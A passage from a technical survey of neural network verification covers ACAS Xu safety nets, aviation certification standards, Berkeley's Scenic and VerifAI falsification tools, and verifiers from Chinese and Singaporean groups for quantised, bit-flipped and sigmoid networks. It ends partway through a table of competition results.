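*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks give the same advice as the tables they replace. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked don't establish this agreement. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn, which is when the system has to act. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one.

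Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, had proposed a remedy that treats the tables as the specification:

1. They divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
2. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network gives only advice that the table gives at one of the corners.
3. DeepPoly tried first, which took about 15 minutes per network design. Reluplex and Planet then worked on the boxes it left undecided, for two to three days.
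4. Wherever the proof failed, the designers stored the original table entries. This store is the safety net.

In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise it uses the network. The proofs therefore guarantee that the combined system never departs from the table's advice in the sense of step 2, although the network alone matched the table in only about 95% of cases.

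Damour and colleagues limited the guarantee to encounters in which the two aircraft fly at 438 and 414 feet per second and have already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes. Covering every combination of speeds in the tables would take 121 times as many, or 36.8 million. If the share of difficult boxes stayed the same, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German aerospace centre DLR checked their networks without a verifier. They ran the networks at every grid point of two simplified collision-avoidance tables and stored the points where the networks' answers differed from the tables'. The result was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one. Their check covers every grid point but not the space between them,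 while a verifier's proof covers whole boxes of inputs.

Boniol and colleagues, at ONERA and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO in Toulouse, replaced the network with binary decision diagrams. These store the advice as a series of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the input, and merge any branches that lead to the same answers. Putting the tests in a better order reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagrams match the tables exactly, and checking a property on them takes only simple logical operations. The method needs a complete table, so it would not help with a network that processes camera images.

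Airbus and CEA continued with the hybrid design, using networks with numbers rounded to 8-bit integers, as in many embedded systems. Most of the arithmetic in such networks is exact, and PyRAT adds an error term for each step that isn't. Its proofs therefore apply to the arithmetic the aircraft would use.

### Toulouse and École Polytechnique

Much of this work takes place in Toulouse, near Airbus. ANITI, the city's artificial intelligence institute, hosts a research chair on certification held by Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the national aerospace research centre. In *CertifAI chair* (2023), Pagetti lists contributions to the planned aviation standard and to the certification group of DEEL, a project that links Toulouse with Quebec. DEEL also publishes software for training networks with a small Lipschitz constant, so that a single run of the network can certify an answer.

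Airbus has published its own tools, including decomon, a library that computes linear bounds like CROWN's for networks built in Keras. In 2022 Guillaume Vidot, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues studied a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. They checked whether the estimate always moves in the right direction when an input changes, for instance whether it ever gets shorter when the brakes are worse. Their MILP method computes lower and upper limits on the share of the input space where this property fails. Engineers can use these limits to judge how much of the network's operating range needs another safeguard.

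Another French project, DeepGreen, supports Aidge, an open platform for putting networks on embedded hardware. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Pires and colleagues, 2024) describes building such an ecosystem as a strategic choice, meant to reduce French and European dependence on American companies. This is another reason the state pays for these tools.

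At École Polytechnique, Goubault and Putot now work mainly on networks inside control loops. Their tool RINO (2022) computes a set that contains every reachable state and a smaller set of states that the system can certainly reach. The system is unsafe if the smaller set contains an unsafe state, but the result is inconclusive if only the larger set does. With other colleagues, they also tried tropical geometry, which is based on an arithmetic where addition means taking the larger of two numbers. ReLU is linear in this arithmetic, but ordinary weighted sums are not.

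### Certification in 2026

In 2026 aviation still had no finished standard for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a concept paper with objectives for applicants, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued initial guidance. A joint group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, was writing the detailed standard, known as ED-324 and ARP6983. Christensen and colleagues described it as forthcoming in August 2026. Researchers have worked from drafts for years. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues based their argument for ACAS Xu on a draft and warned that the final objectives might differ.

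Pagetti places the new standard below the existing rules for whole aircraft systems and above those for ordinary software and electronics. It covers the steps specific to machine learning: defining the conditions in which the network will operate, managing the data, designing the model, and verifying it.

According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks in its paper for evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its operating conditions, including rare ones, and for verification against a formal specification. Statistical tests alone can't provide this, so formal proofs are a natural source of evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored this in ForMuLA, a 2023 study of a network that predicts a component's remaining life. The competition uses a Collins benchmark on the same task.

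A proof covers only part of the argument, however. Damour and colleagues had tables that served as a complete specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for a network that recognises a runway. A proof of local robustness shows that small changes to the input don't alter such a network's answer, not that the answer is right. A proof about the trained model is also of little use if the version on the aircraft computes something different. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, addresses this last problem.

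So far, developers have shown that learned components, such as a classifier of runway signs, can follow conventional aviation processes only up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. Christensen and colleagues conclude that higher levels need assurance methods designed for learned components.

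## Berkeley: finding failures of whole systems with VerifAI and Scenic

Like the builders of Marabou, Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, has a background in logic solvers. He co-wrote a handbook chapter on SMT solvers with Clark Barrett. His group simulates whole machines, such as self-driving cars, and searches for conditions in which they fail, rather than proving properties of networks. It built Scenic to describe the situations to test and VerifAI to run the search.

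The group chose this approach because some networks are hard to specify. Engineers can write down what an ACAS Xu network should do, but nobody can write a formula for the pixel values that show a pedestrian. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose stating the requirement for the whole system instead. For example, "the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects" is easy to formalise and does not mention the network.

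A proof of that requirement would also need a model of the car's surroundings. Formal methods usually use a model that allows more behaviours than can occur in reality, as relaxations do for networks. Seshia and colleagues argue that in rush-hour traffic such a model would produce too many impossible accidents to be useful. They also expect that no algorithm can settle every case, which the Imperial group later proved for neural agents. They therefore accept methods that can find violations but cannot rule them out, as chip designers do when they check simulated circuits against formal assertions.

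### Scoring a run by how nearly it fails

The group writes requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A true or false result gives a search little guidance, because all safe runs get the same result. The tools therefore compute a score, called robustness (unrelated to local robustness), that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The score for "always" is the lowest score over time, and for "eventually" it is the highest. The score for "and" is the lower of the two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

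Suppose a car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the distances during a run are 6, 4, 3.1 and 5 metres. The margins are 3.5, 1.5, 0.6 and 2.5 metres, so the score is the smallest, 0.6. A run that scores 0.2 comes closer to failing, and the search can try more conditions like those in that run.

For the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), only 0.075% of inputs violate y ≤ 1.997, so 1,000 random draws would miss them all 47% of the time. But the score, 1.997 − y, falls as x1 grows, so a search that moves toward lower scores soon reaches a violation.

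### Searching where perception errors matter

Even with a score, a search over camera images is hopeless. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search by first leaving the network out. They demonstrate the method on an emergency braking system:

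1. Replace the image classifier with one that is always right, and simulate many starting speeds and distances.
2. Repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. In this "region of uncertainty", the classifier's answer can decide whether the car crashes.
4. Generate pictures for that region only, and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
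5. Run the complete system on those pictures and starts.

The simulated car used radar up to 30 metres and relied on the camera beyond that, so the region contained only starting distances greater than 30 metres. The pictures varied in brightness and in the sideways position and distance of the car ahead. After 1,000 samples, the researchers saw that AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With a dim picture of such a car 40 metres ahead, the braking system failed to prevent a collision from a starting speed of 25 miles per hour.

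Many classifier errors were harmless. When the car started at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres away, it stopped in time even though the classifier was wrong. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, but the system used radar at that range. Analysing the classifier alone could not have distinguished these errors from the dangerous ones.

Dreossi and colleagues noted that their scheme could also produce proofs if a verifier proved the idealised systems safe and the search covered the whole region of uncertainty. They did not expect this to work for the complicated systems they had in mind.

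### Scenic: programs that describe scenes

Placing a dozen cars at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap. Scenic lets a user say which scenes make sense, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe it as a probabilistic programming language. Each program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and every run draws one scene from it. Here is a short invented program, in the syntax of that paper:

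```
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = Car left of spot by Range(0.2, 0.6),
         facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to parked) > 8
require[0.7] (distance from ego to parked) < 20
```

The first line puts the car under test, called "ego", at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The second picks a random point on the kerb that is visible from the ego car. The next statement parks another car 0.2 to 0.6 metres from the kerb, turned by up to 5 degrees. Scenic calculates the position of the parked car's centre from the width of the model it randomly picks. The last two lines require a distance of more than 8 metres in every scene and less than 20 metres in at least 70% of scenes. By default, Scenic also requires that objects don't overlap and that everything is visible from the ego car.

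Four draws might look like this:

| Distance between cars | Gap to kerb | Angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 0.3 m | 2° | kept |
| 6 m | 0.5 m | −4° | discarded, too close |
| 17 m | 0.2 m | 5° | kept |
| 27 m | 0.4 m | −1° | kept, among the 30% allowed beyond 20 m |

A simulator then turns each scene into images. Nobody has to label them by hand, because each scene includes every car's position. Scenic can also give objects behaviours, so the parked car could wait until the ego car is within 15 metres and then pull out. At each time step, Scenic sends every object's action to the simulator and reads back the new positions. A program written for the general driving library can run unchanged in several simulators.

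### VerifAI's search loop

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, combined these ideas in a toolkit that treats the simulator as a black box. A typical use has five steps:

1. The user defines an abstract feature space, which consists of a few meaningful quantities, such as positions and weather, instead of pixels. A Scenic program can serve as the definition.
2. A sampler picks values. Some samplers ignore earlier results, such as random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly. Others learn from them: cross-entropy sampling makes values more likely if they led to low scores.
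3. The simulator runs the test, and a monitor scores it against the requirement.
4. Failures go into an error table with one row per failure and one column per feature, which helps the user find what they have in common.
5. The user generates new training images from the failures and retrains the network.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind traffic cones. VerifAI varied the colours and positions, and found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The simulated car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

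### The taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, steers an aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. An ordinary controller then steers using these estimates. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their Scenic program varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the plane's starting position and angle. The plane could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, so they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Boeing did not at first share the training images, so the Berkeley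 team had no hints about which conditions might cause failures.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the system met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Plotting the scores against each feature showed that the system did badly in the early morning and on clear afternoons, although it did well at noon, when the light was brightest. It also veered off where another runway crosses and hides the markings. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow entered the picture after noon, and when they switched shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position, every failure they retested disappeared, so the controller was not at fault.

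They then retrained the network on new sets of images, each as large as the original:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from more varied images that did not target the failures. The extra images of the crossing helped there but made the network worse on the rest of the runway. When the team instead added crossing images to the existing training set, the success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

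### From simulation to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures in simulation can also happen in reality. They used a real car at a track in California, working with LG Electronics and a regional branch of the American Automobile Association (AAA). The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. Three numbers defined each test: how long the dummy waited, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it hesitated.

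VerifAI ran 1,294 tests in a detailed digital copy of the track, and 2% broke the rule that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The team chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
| Safe, some only narrowly | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

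If simulator results were unrelated to track results, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 100. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because repeated runs of the same test are not independent.

Distances in individual tests matched poorly between simulation and track. In one test the car stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Even when the team fed recorded track conditions back into the simulator, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was good enough to pick useful tests but not to support guarantees about the real car. Picking useful tests matters because track testing takes a lot of labour. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half-day for about 25 runs.

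Replaying the data suggested that Apollo failed to see the pedestrian in only one of the six unsafe runs. It predicted the pedestrian's path wrongly in another, and kept switching between yielding and overtaking in the other four. Proofs about the perception network would not have prevented most of these failures.

### Why the group prefers failures, and the objection

The Berkeley researchers argue that the failures they find could easily occur in the real world, unlike tiny changes to pixels. The shadow, for example, changes many pixels by far more than local robustness usually allows, so a robustness proof for a shadow-free image would not have covered it. The developers also learned from the failure what to fix. Verifiers from control engineering, such as those from Vanderbilt and Munich, cover closed loops, but mostly with controllers that read a few measured values instead of camera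 images.

People who want guarantees object that finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. Random testing can put a limit on the failure rate, but it takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a system fails in less than one run in a million, a tester needs about three million random runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, as in the taxiing study, that is nearly three years of simulated time. The result also depends on the simulator and on the distribution written into the program, a weakness it shares with Liverpool's reliability estimates. Fremont and colleagues, for example, had to choose how often it rained before they could report 55.2% for TaxiNet. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) discusses the need for firmer statistics in driving tests. Searches guided by the score deliberately oversample failures, so they give no direct estimate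 of how often failures happen.

The objection is strongest for rare failures and for certification, where a manufacturer has to show the absence of failures. It has less force during development, because engineers don't need a proof to know that a system failing 45% of its runs needs work.

### Combining tests with proofs

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) partly answer the objection in *ScenicProver*. Their tool splits a system into components, and the user supports each component's requirement with simulations, a machine-checked proof or a stated assumption. One of their examples is a braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is accurate in clear air, and the camera has no accuracy guarantee. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera's reading.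 The researchers proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used simulations for the other conditions.

After 1,000 random simulations without a failure, a tester can be 99% confident that at least 99.54% of runs are safe. If a proof covers half of the situations, the same 1,000 simulations count as about 2,000, and the figure rises to 99.77%. But Vin and colleagues assume that full braking works as expected at least 99% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole system cannot exceed 99%. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated system.

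They wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. For a drone example of similar complexity, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. An AI can safely do this work because the tool, not the AI, generates the statements to prove, and Lean checks the proofs.

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of simulations in another way. They simulate a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout separately, then combine the results to estimate how a car would do on routes made of these pieces. A car leaving a straight road enters an intersection at different speeds from a car that starts there, so they give more weight to intersection runs that start in a state similar to that of a car leaving the straight road. They also track past events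 that a safety rule depends on, such as whether the car has already nearly stopped once.

On one route, a straight road followed by an intersection, the car obeyed a rule against crawling in 67.5% of full simulations, and the combined estimate was 70.7%. The worst of the 28 estimates was 42.6%, compared with 31.0% in full simulation. Given the same total computing time, the two methods were about equally precise, so the benefit comes from reusing the same runs for many routes.

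### Who maintains the tools

Daniel Fremont, the first author of the Scenic papers, moved to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where his group still works on Scenic with Seshia's. VerifAI and Scenic are both open source, in Berkeley's public repositories. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) describes a major update that added true three-dimensional geometry, so objects can have any shape, and richer requirements about what happens over time. Pomalapally and colleagues began their 2026 prototype as a class project at Berkeley and built it into VerifAI.

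Other researchers now use Scenic as a common format for driving tests. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a benchmark written in Scenic for self-driving software, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs.

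## Research groups in China and Singapore

Most of the researchers in China and Singapore who work on neural network verifiers came from model checking or software engineering. Lijun Zhang, at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, worked on probabilistic model checking, the technique used by Oxford's PRISM tool. Fu Song, who moved to the same institute from ShanghaiTech University, had used model checking to detect malware. Jun Sun of Singapore Management University had developed the model checker PAT with Jin Song Dong of the National University of Singapore. Min Zhang's group at East China Normal University in Shanghai came from software engineering. These researchers often publish together, and many of their tools extend verifiers from other countries, especially DeepPoly and Marabou.

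### Shrinking the region where a proof fails

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepSRGR, a tool for cases where DeepPoly's bounds are too loose to prove a property. DeepSRGR combines DeepPoly's linear constraints with the condition that the property fails. Any violation must satisfy all of these constraints, so if linear programming finds no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, DeepSRGR uses linear programming to compute narrower ranges for the inputs and undecided ReLUs, then runs DeepPoly again.

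In their illustration, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the outputs are y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5), and y2 should always be larger than y1:

1. The second ReLU is always active. The first has an input between −2 and 2, so its upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. DeepPoly gets y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5.
2. A violation needs this expression to be 0 or less. That leaves only x1 from −1 to 0 and x2 from −1 to −2/3.
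3. The first ReLU's input now lies between −1/3 and 1, and its upper line becomes 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.25.
4. With the new line, y2 − y1 is at least 0.25, so no violation exists.

On the usual example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), this method gives the same bound of 2.4 as the relaxed clipping that alpha-beta-CROWN added five years later. But DeepSRGR solves linear programs for every input and undecided ReLU, which takes a long time. Yang and colleagues tested it on 50 digit images per network:

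| Network | Change per pixel | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 layers of 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

The tool stopped after five rounds. On the first network, it proved two of the 15 remaining properties when run for 20 rounds, and no others when run for 50.

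The same method can put an upper limit on the share of inputs that violate a property, a problem closer to probabilistic model checking. DeepSRGR gets this limit by adding up the volumes of the boxes it can't rule out. In the example network, 14% of inputs violate y ≤ 1.5. The first pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so violations can occur only where x1 is above −0.5, which covers 75% of the square. Further rounds lower the limit towards one third. Unlike Liverpool's reliability estimates, which depend on samples, this limit is proven, except that DeepSRGR does not account for rounding errors. On ACAS Xu networks, DeepSRGR's limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than three quarters of the tests. Yang and colleagues published the code.

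### Learning clauses from failed cases

DeepCDCL, which Lijun Zhang's group built with Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, learns clauses as NeuralSAT does. It uses Z3 to manage the clauses and Marabou to check each case. The main difficulty is finding out which splits caused a case to fail. Suppose the example network has a third ReLU, c = ReLU(x1), that doesn't affect y, and the search has just ruled out y ≥ 2.5 for the case "c active, a inactive". DeepCDCL then proceeds as follows:

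1. It gives each of the two split conditions a slack, an amount by which a linear program may break it.
2. The program finds the smallest total slack that makes y ≥ 2.5 possible. ReLU(b) is at most 2, so ReLU(a) must be at least 0.5. The condition on a needs a slack of 0.5 and the condition on c needs none.
3. DeepCDCL removes the slack from the condition on a. The program now has no solution, so this condition is enough to cause the conflict, and the learned clause is "a is active".

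This analysis is often too slow for the search to wait for, so DeepCDCL runs it in separate threads. These threads analyze the most recent failed case and add the clauses they learn to a shared pool.

Liu and colleagues gave DeepCDCL and Marabou 20 threads each. On ACAS Xu, with a limit of half an hour per query, DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties than Marabou and found two more violations. On digit classifiers, it proved four more properties but found six fewer violations. In one digit query, it examined 17 states, compared with Marabou's 179. Like PICID, DeepCDCL gained mainly by proving more properties. But it also splits the input region a limited number of times and uses a simplified version of Marabou's data structures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from clause learning. PICID's comparison is better evidence of clause learning's effect because it switched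 the technique on and off in one solver.

### Splitting where the bound fails

Fu Song has also worked with Jingyang Li and Guoqiang Li of Shanghai Jiao Tong University on choosing which ReLU to split. Their 2026 paper, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, presents DRG-BaB, a splitting rule for alpha-beta-CROWN. The rule first finds the input at which the bound is worst. This step needs no extra solver because the bound is linear in the inputs.

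In the example, the bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1. The bound doesn't depend on x2, so the rule sets x2 to the lower end of its range, −1. At that point a is 0 and b is 2. The triangle allows ReLU(a) to be 1 instead of 0 but is exact for ReLU(b), so the rule splits on a.

For each ReLU, the rule multiplies this error by the ReLU's weight in the bound. It counts only errors from the upper line, because alpha-beta-CROWN can already improve the lower line by adjusting its slope. The tests compared it with BaBSR and filtered smart branching, the two Oxford rules. These are averages per query on three CIFAR-10 classifiers:

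| Network | Cases, BaBSR | Cases, DRG-BaB | Cases, filtered smart branching | Time, BaBSR | Time, DRG-BaB | Time, filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 26.1 s |

DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the queries for the wide network, but a few hard queries made its average worse. Filtered smart branching was still the fastest on both the wide and the base network.

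### Networks that compute with integers

Developers often round a network's numbers to integers of 8 bits or fewer so that it runs on small devices. This is called quantisation, and a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the rounded one. If x1 in the example network goes up to 0.8, the output never exceeds 1.8, so y ≤ 1.9 holds. But if the device rounds each hidden value to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the input (0.8, 1) gives a = 1.8, which becomes 2, and the property fails. Rounding can also make a property hold. If x1 goes up to 0.7, the original network reaches 1.7 and violates y ≤ 1.6, while the rounded one never exceeds 1.5.

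Ordinary verifiers rely on each ReLU having two linear pieces. A rounded neuron's output is a staircase, with five steps in this example and up to 64 for a 6-bit neuron. Fixing the neuron as active leaves most of the steps, so splitting on its sign doesn't produce a linear problem. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) notes that methods for ordinary ReLU networks therefore can't be applied efficiently. Earlier tools for quantised networks encoded the arithmetic bit by bit for SAT or SMT solvers, which limited them to small networks.

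Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, whose authors include Fu Song, Min Zhang and Jun Sun, wrote the staircase as an integer program instead. For the ReLU on a, with output f, the five steps need five variables that are each 0 or 1:

v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5 = 1

f = 0.5·v2 + 1·v3 + 1.5·v4 + 2·v5

a ≥ −2·v1 + 0.25·v2 + 0.75·v3 + 1.25·v4 + 1.75·v5

a < 0.25·v1 + 0.75·v2 + 1.25·v3 + 1.75·v4 + 3·v5

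If a is 1.8, only v5 = 1 satisfies the last two lines, so f is 2. A neuron needs four constraints however many steps it has, but one variable for each step. QVIP therefore computes intervals first and drops the steps a neuron can't reach.

QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the best earlier verifier for quantized networks, but its test networks had only 64 to 100 hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with fewer bits were about as accurate as those with more but much less robust, even though their training had allowed for the rounding. They released their benchmarks and data.

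In the extreme case, a binarised network, every weight and hidden value is one of two numbers, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula. Song's group turned such networks into binary decision diagrams to count exactly how many inputs the network gets wrong. Teodora Baluta and colleagues at the National University of Singapore had estimated such counts in 2019 with approximate counting algorithms.

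*QEBVerif* (2022), by Yedi Zhang, Song and Sun, bounds how far rounding can move a network's output by tracking the difference between the original and rounded networks layer by layer. In the example, separate DeepPoly bounds of 0 to 3 for each network would only show that the outputs differ by at most 3. But rounding to multiples of 0.5 changes each hidden value by at most 0.25, so the outputs differ by at most 0.5. If the quick analysis isn't precise enough, the tool calls a MILP solver.

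*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) still treats QEBVerif as the state of the art. On ACAS Xu networks with the smallest input regions, the paper's constrained zonotopes gave error ranges 70% to 85% narrower than one version of QEBVerif's quick analysis, in 65% to 80% less time. QEBVerif gave narrower ranges on larger regions. The comparison left out QEBVerif's MILP stage.

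### Flipped bits

Attackers can also change a network's weights after deployment. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues, including Song, Sun and Dong, present BFAVerifier, which checks whether any such flip could break a property.

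Suppose the example network stores its weights as 4-bit integers in units of 1/7. The weight −1 in b = x1 − x2 is then stored as −7. Flipping one of its bits turns it into −8, −5, −3 or 1. If the stored integer becomes 1, the weight is 1/7, and at the input (1, 1) the output rises from 2 to 3.14, which violates y ≤ 2.5.

BFAVerifier treats a weight as an unknown number in a range, here from −8/7 to 1/7, and extends DeepPoly's rules to such weights. This avoids checking each flip as a separate network, which would take a long time because every bit of every weight gives a new one. Wide ranges give loose bounds, so BFAVerifier can split a range into pieces. If the property remains unproved, it uses a MILP solver. It assumes that the device rounds only the weights and biases, so the ReLUs keep their two linear pieces and DeepPoly's lines still apply.

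Zhang and colleagues tested their analysis on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to four flipped bits. It was up to 30 times faster than running DeepPoly on every flipped network and proved about as many properties.

### Lines around sigmoid curves

Min Zhang's group studied which straight lines to draw around sigmoid and similar curves. Imperial's VeriNet chooses the line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, show that this doesn't always give the best result for the network. Replace the ReLUs in the example with sigmoids, written σ, so that each curve runs from −2 to 2. The alternative to VeriNet's line is the tangent at the curve's upper end:

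| Quantity | True maximum | Smallest-area line | Tangent at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x1 + x2) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| σ(x1 + x2) + σ(x1 − x2) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.55 |

A single sigmoid is largest at the upper end of its input range, where the tangent touches the curve. The sum of the two sigmoids is largest when both inputs are 1, close to the point where the smallest-area line touches. In the group's example, one class must score higher than another. The lower limit on the difference between the scores was −0.079 with smallest-area lines, 0.177 with tangents at the ends, and 0.307 with the best lines. Only the last two proved the property, because their limits are positive.

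For networks with one hidden layer, gradient steps can find the best lines. The researchers know of no efficient way to do this for deeper networks. However, they proved that tangents at the ends are best if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input affects all the first-layer neurons in the same direction. Under these conditions, all neurons are largest at the same corner of the region, where the lines touch the curves.

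Their tool, NeWise, uses these tangents. The 251% improvement in the paper's abstract compares the standard deviations of the certified distances, or how much they vary between images. On sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the average distance was 3% to 61% longer than with VeriNet's lines, but these networks classified only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On ordinary networks, NeWise's distances were 0.6% to 35% longer than VeriNet's for all 11 convolutional networks and 7% to 12% shorter for all nine fully connected ones. The code is public.

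### SOCRATES and Peking University

Jun Sun's group released SOCRATES, a platform by Long Pham, Jiaying Li and Sun, in 2020. Like CAISAR, it reads many kinds of network in one format and offers one language for stating properties. Users can add their own analysis methods to the built-in ones, which include searching for violations and checking whether a property holds with a stated probability.

Bohang Zhang, Liwei Wang and colleagues at Peking University designed networks that are easy to certify. In 2021 they replaced each neuron's weighted sum with the largest difference between an input and its weight, plus a constant. This output never changes by more than the largest change in the inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the top two scores are 3 and 2.5, one run of the network is enough to prove that no change below 0.25 per pixel can alter the classification.

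### Ties abroad and the competition

No team from China or Singapore entered a tool in the competition in 2025 or 2026. The only tools from universities in Asia or Australia in Ladner and colleagues' list of 2026 entrants are ACT, from the University of New South Wales, in tenth place, and SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, in twelfth. The benchmarks did include networks close to the Chinese and Singaporean groups' interests, such as three traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only the sign of their input, and several networks with sigmoids.

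The researchers do contribute to tools that have competed. Min Zhang co-authored the paper by Wu and colleagues that describes Marabou 2.0. Yedi Zhang, by then at the National University of Singapore, worked with Marabou's developers Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett on another verifier for quantised networks. That verifier, described in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), uses gradient-based search and bound propagation to speed up an integer program like QVIP's. Lijun Zhang and Liverpool's Huang were publishing together on verification by 2019, five years before DeepCDCL.

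## Which tools are kept working, which are abandoned, and whether results can be reproduced

Of the eight tools in the first competition, in 2020, only Stony Brook's nnenum and Vanderbilt's NNV were still competing in 2026. The table gives the main tools' places in the regular track, where the highest possible score in 2026 was 2,400. A dash means the team did not enter.

| Tool | 2020 to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Score in 2026 |
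|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1st in 2021, 2022 and 2023 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 2,344.0 |
| vibecheck | – | – | – | 2nd | 2,278.6 |
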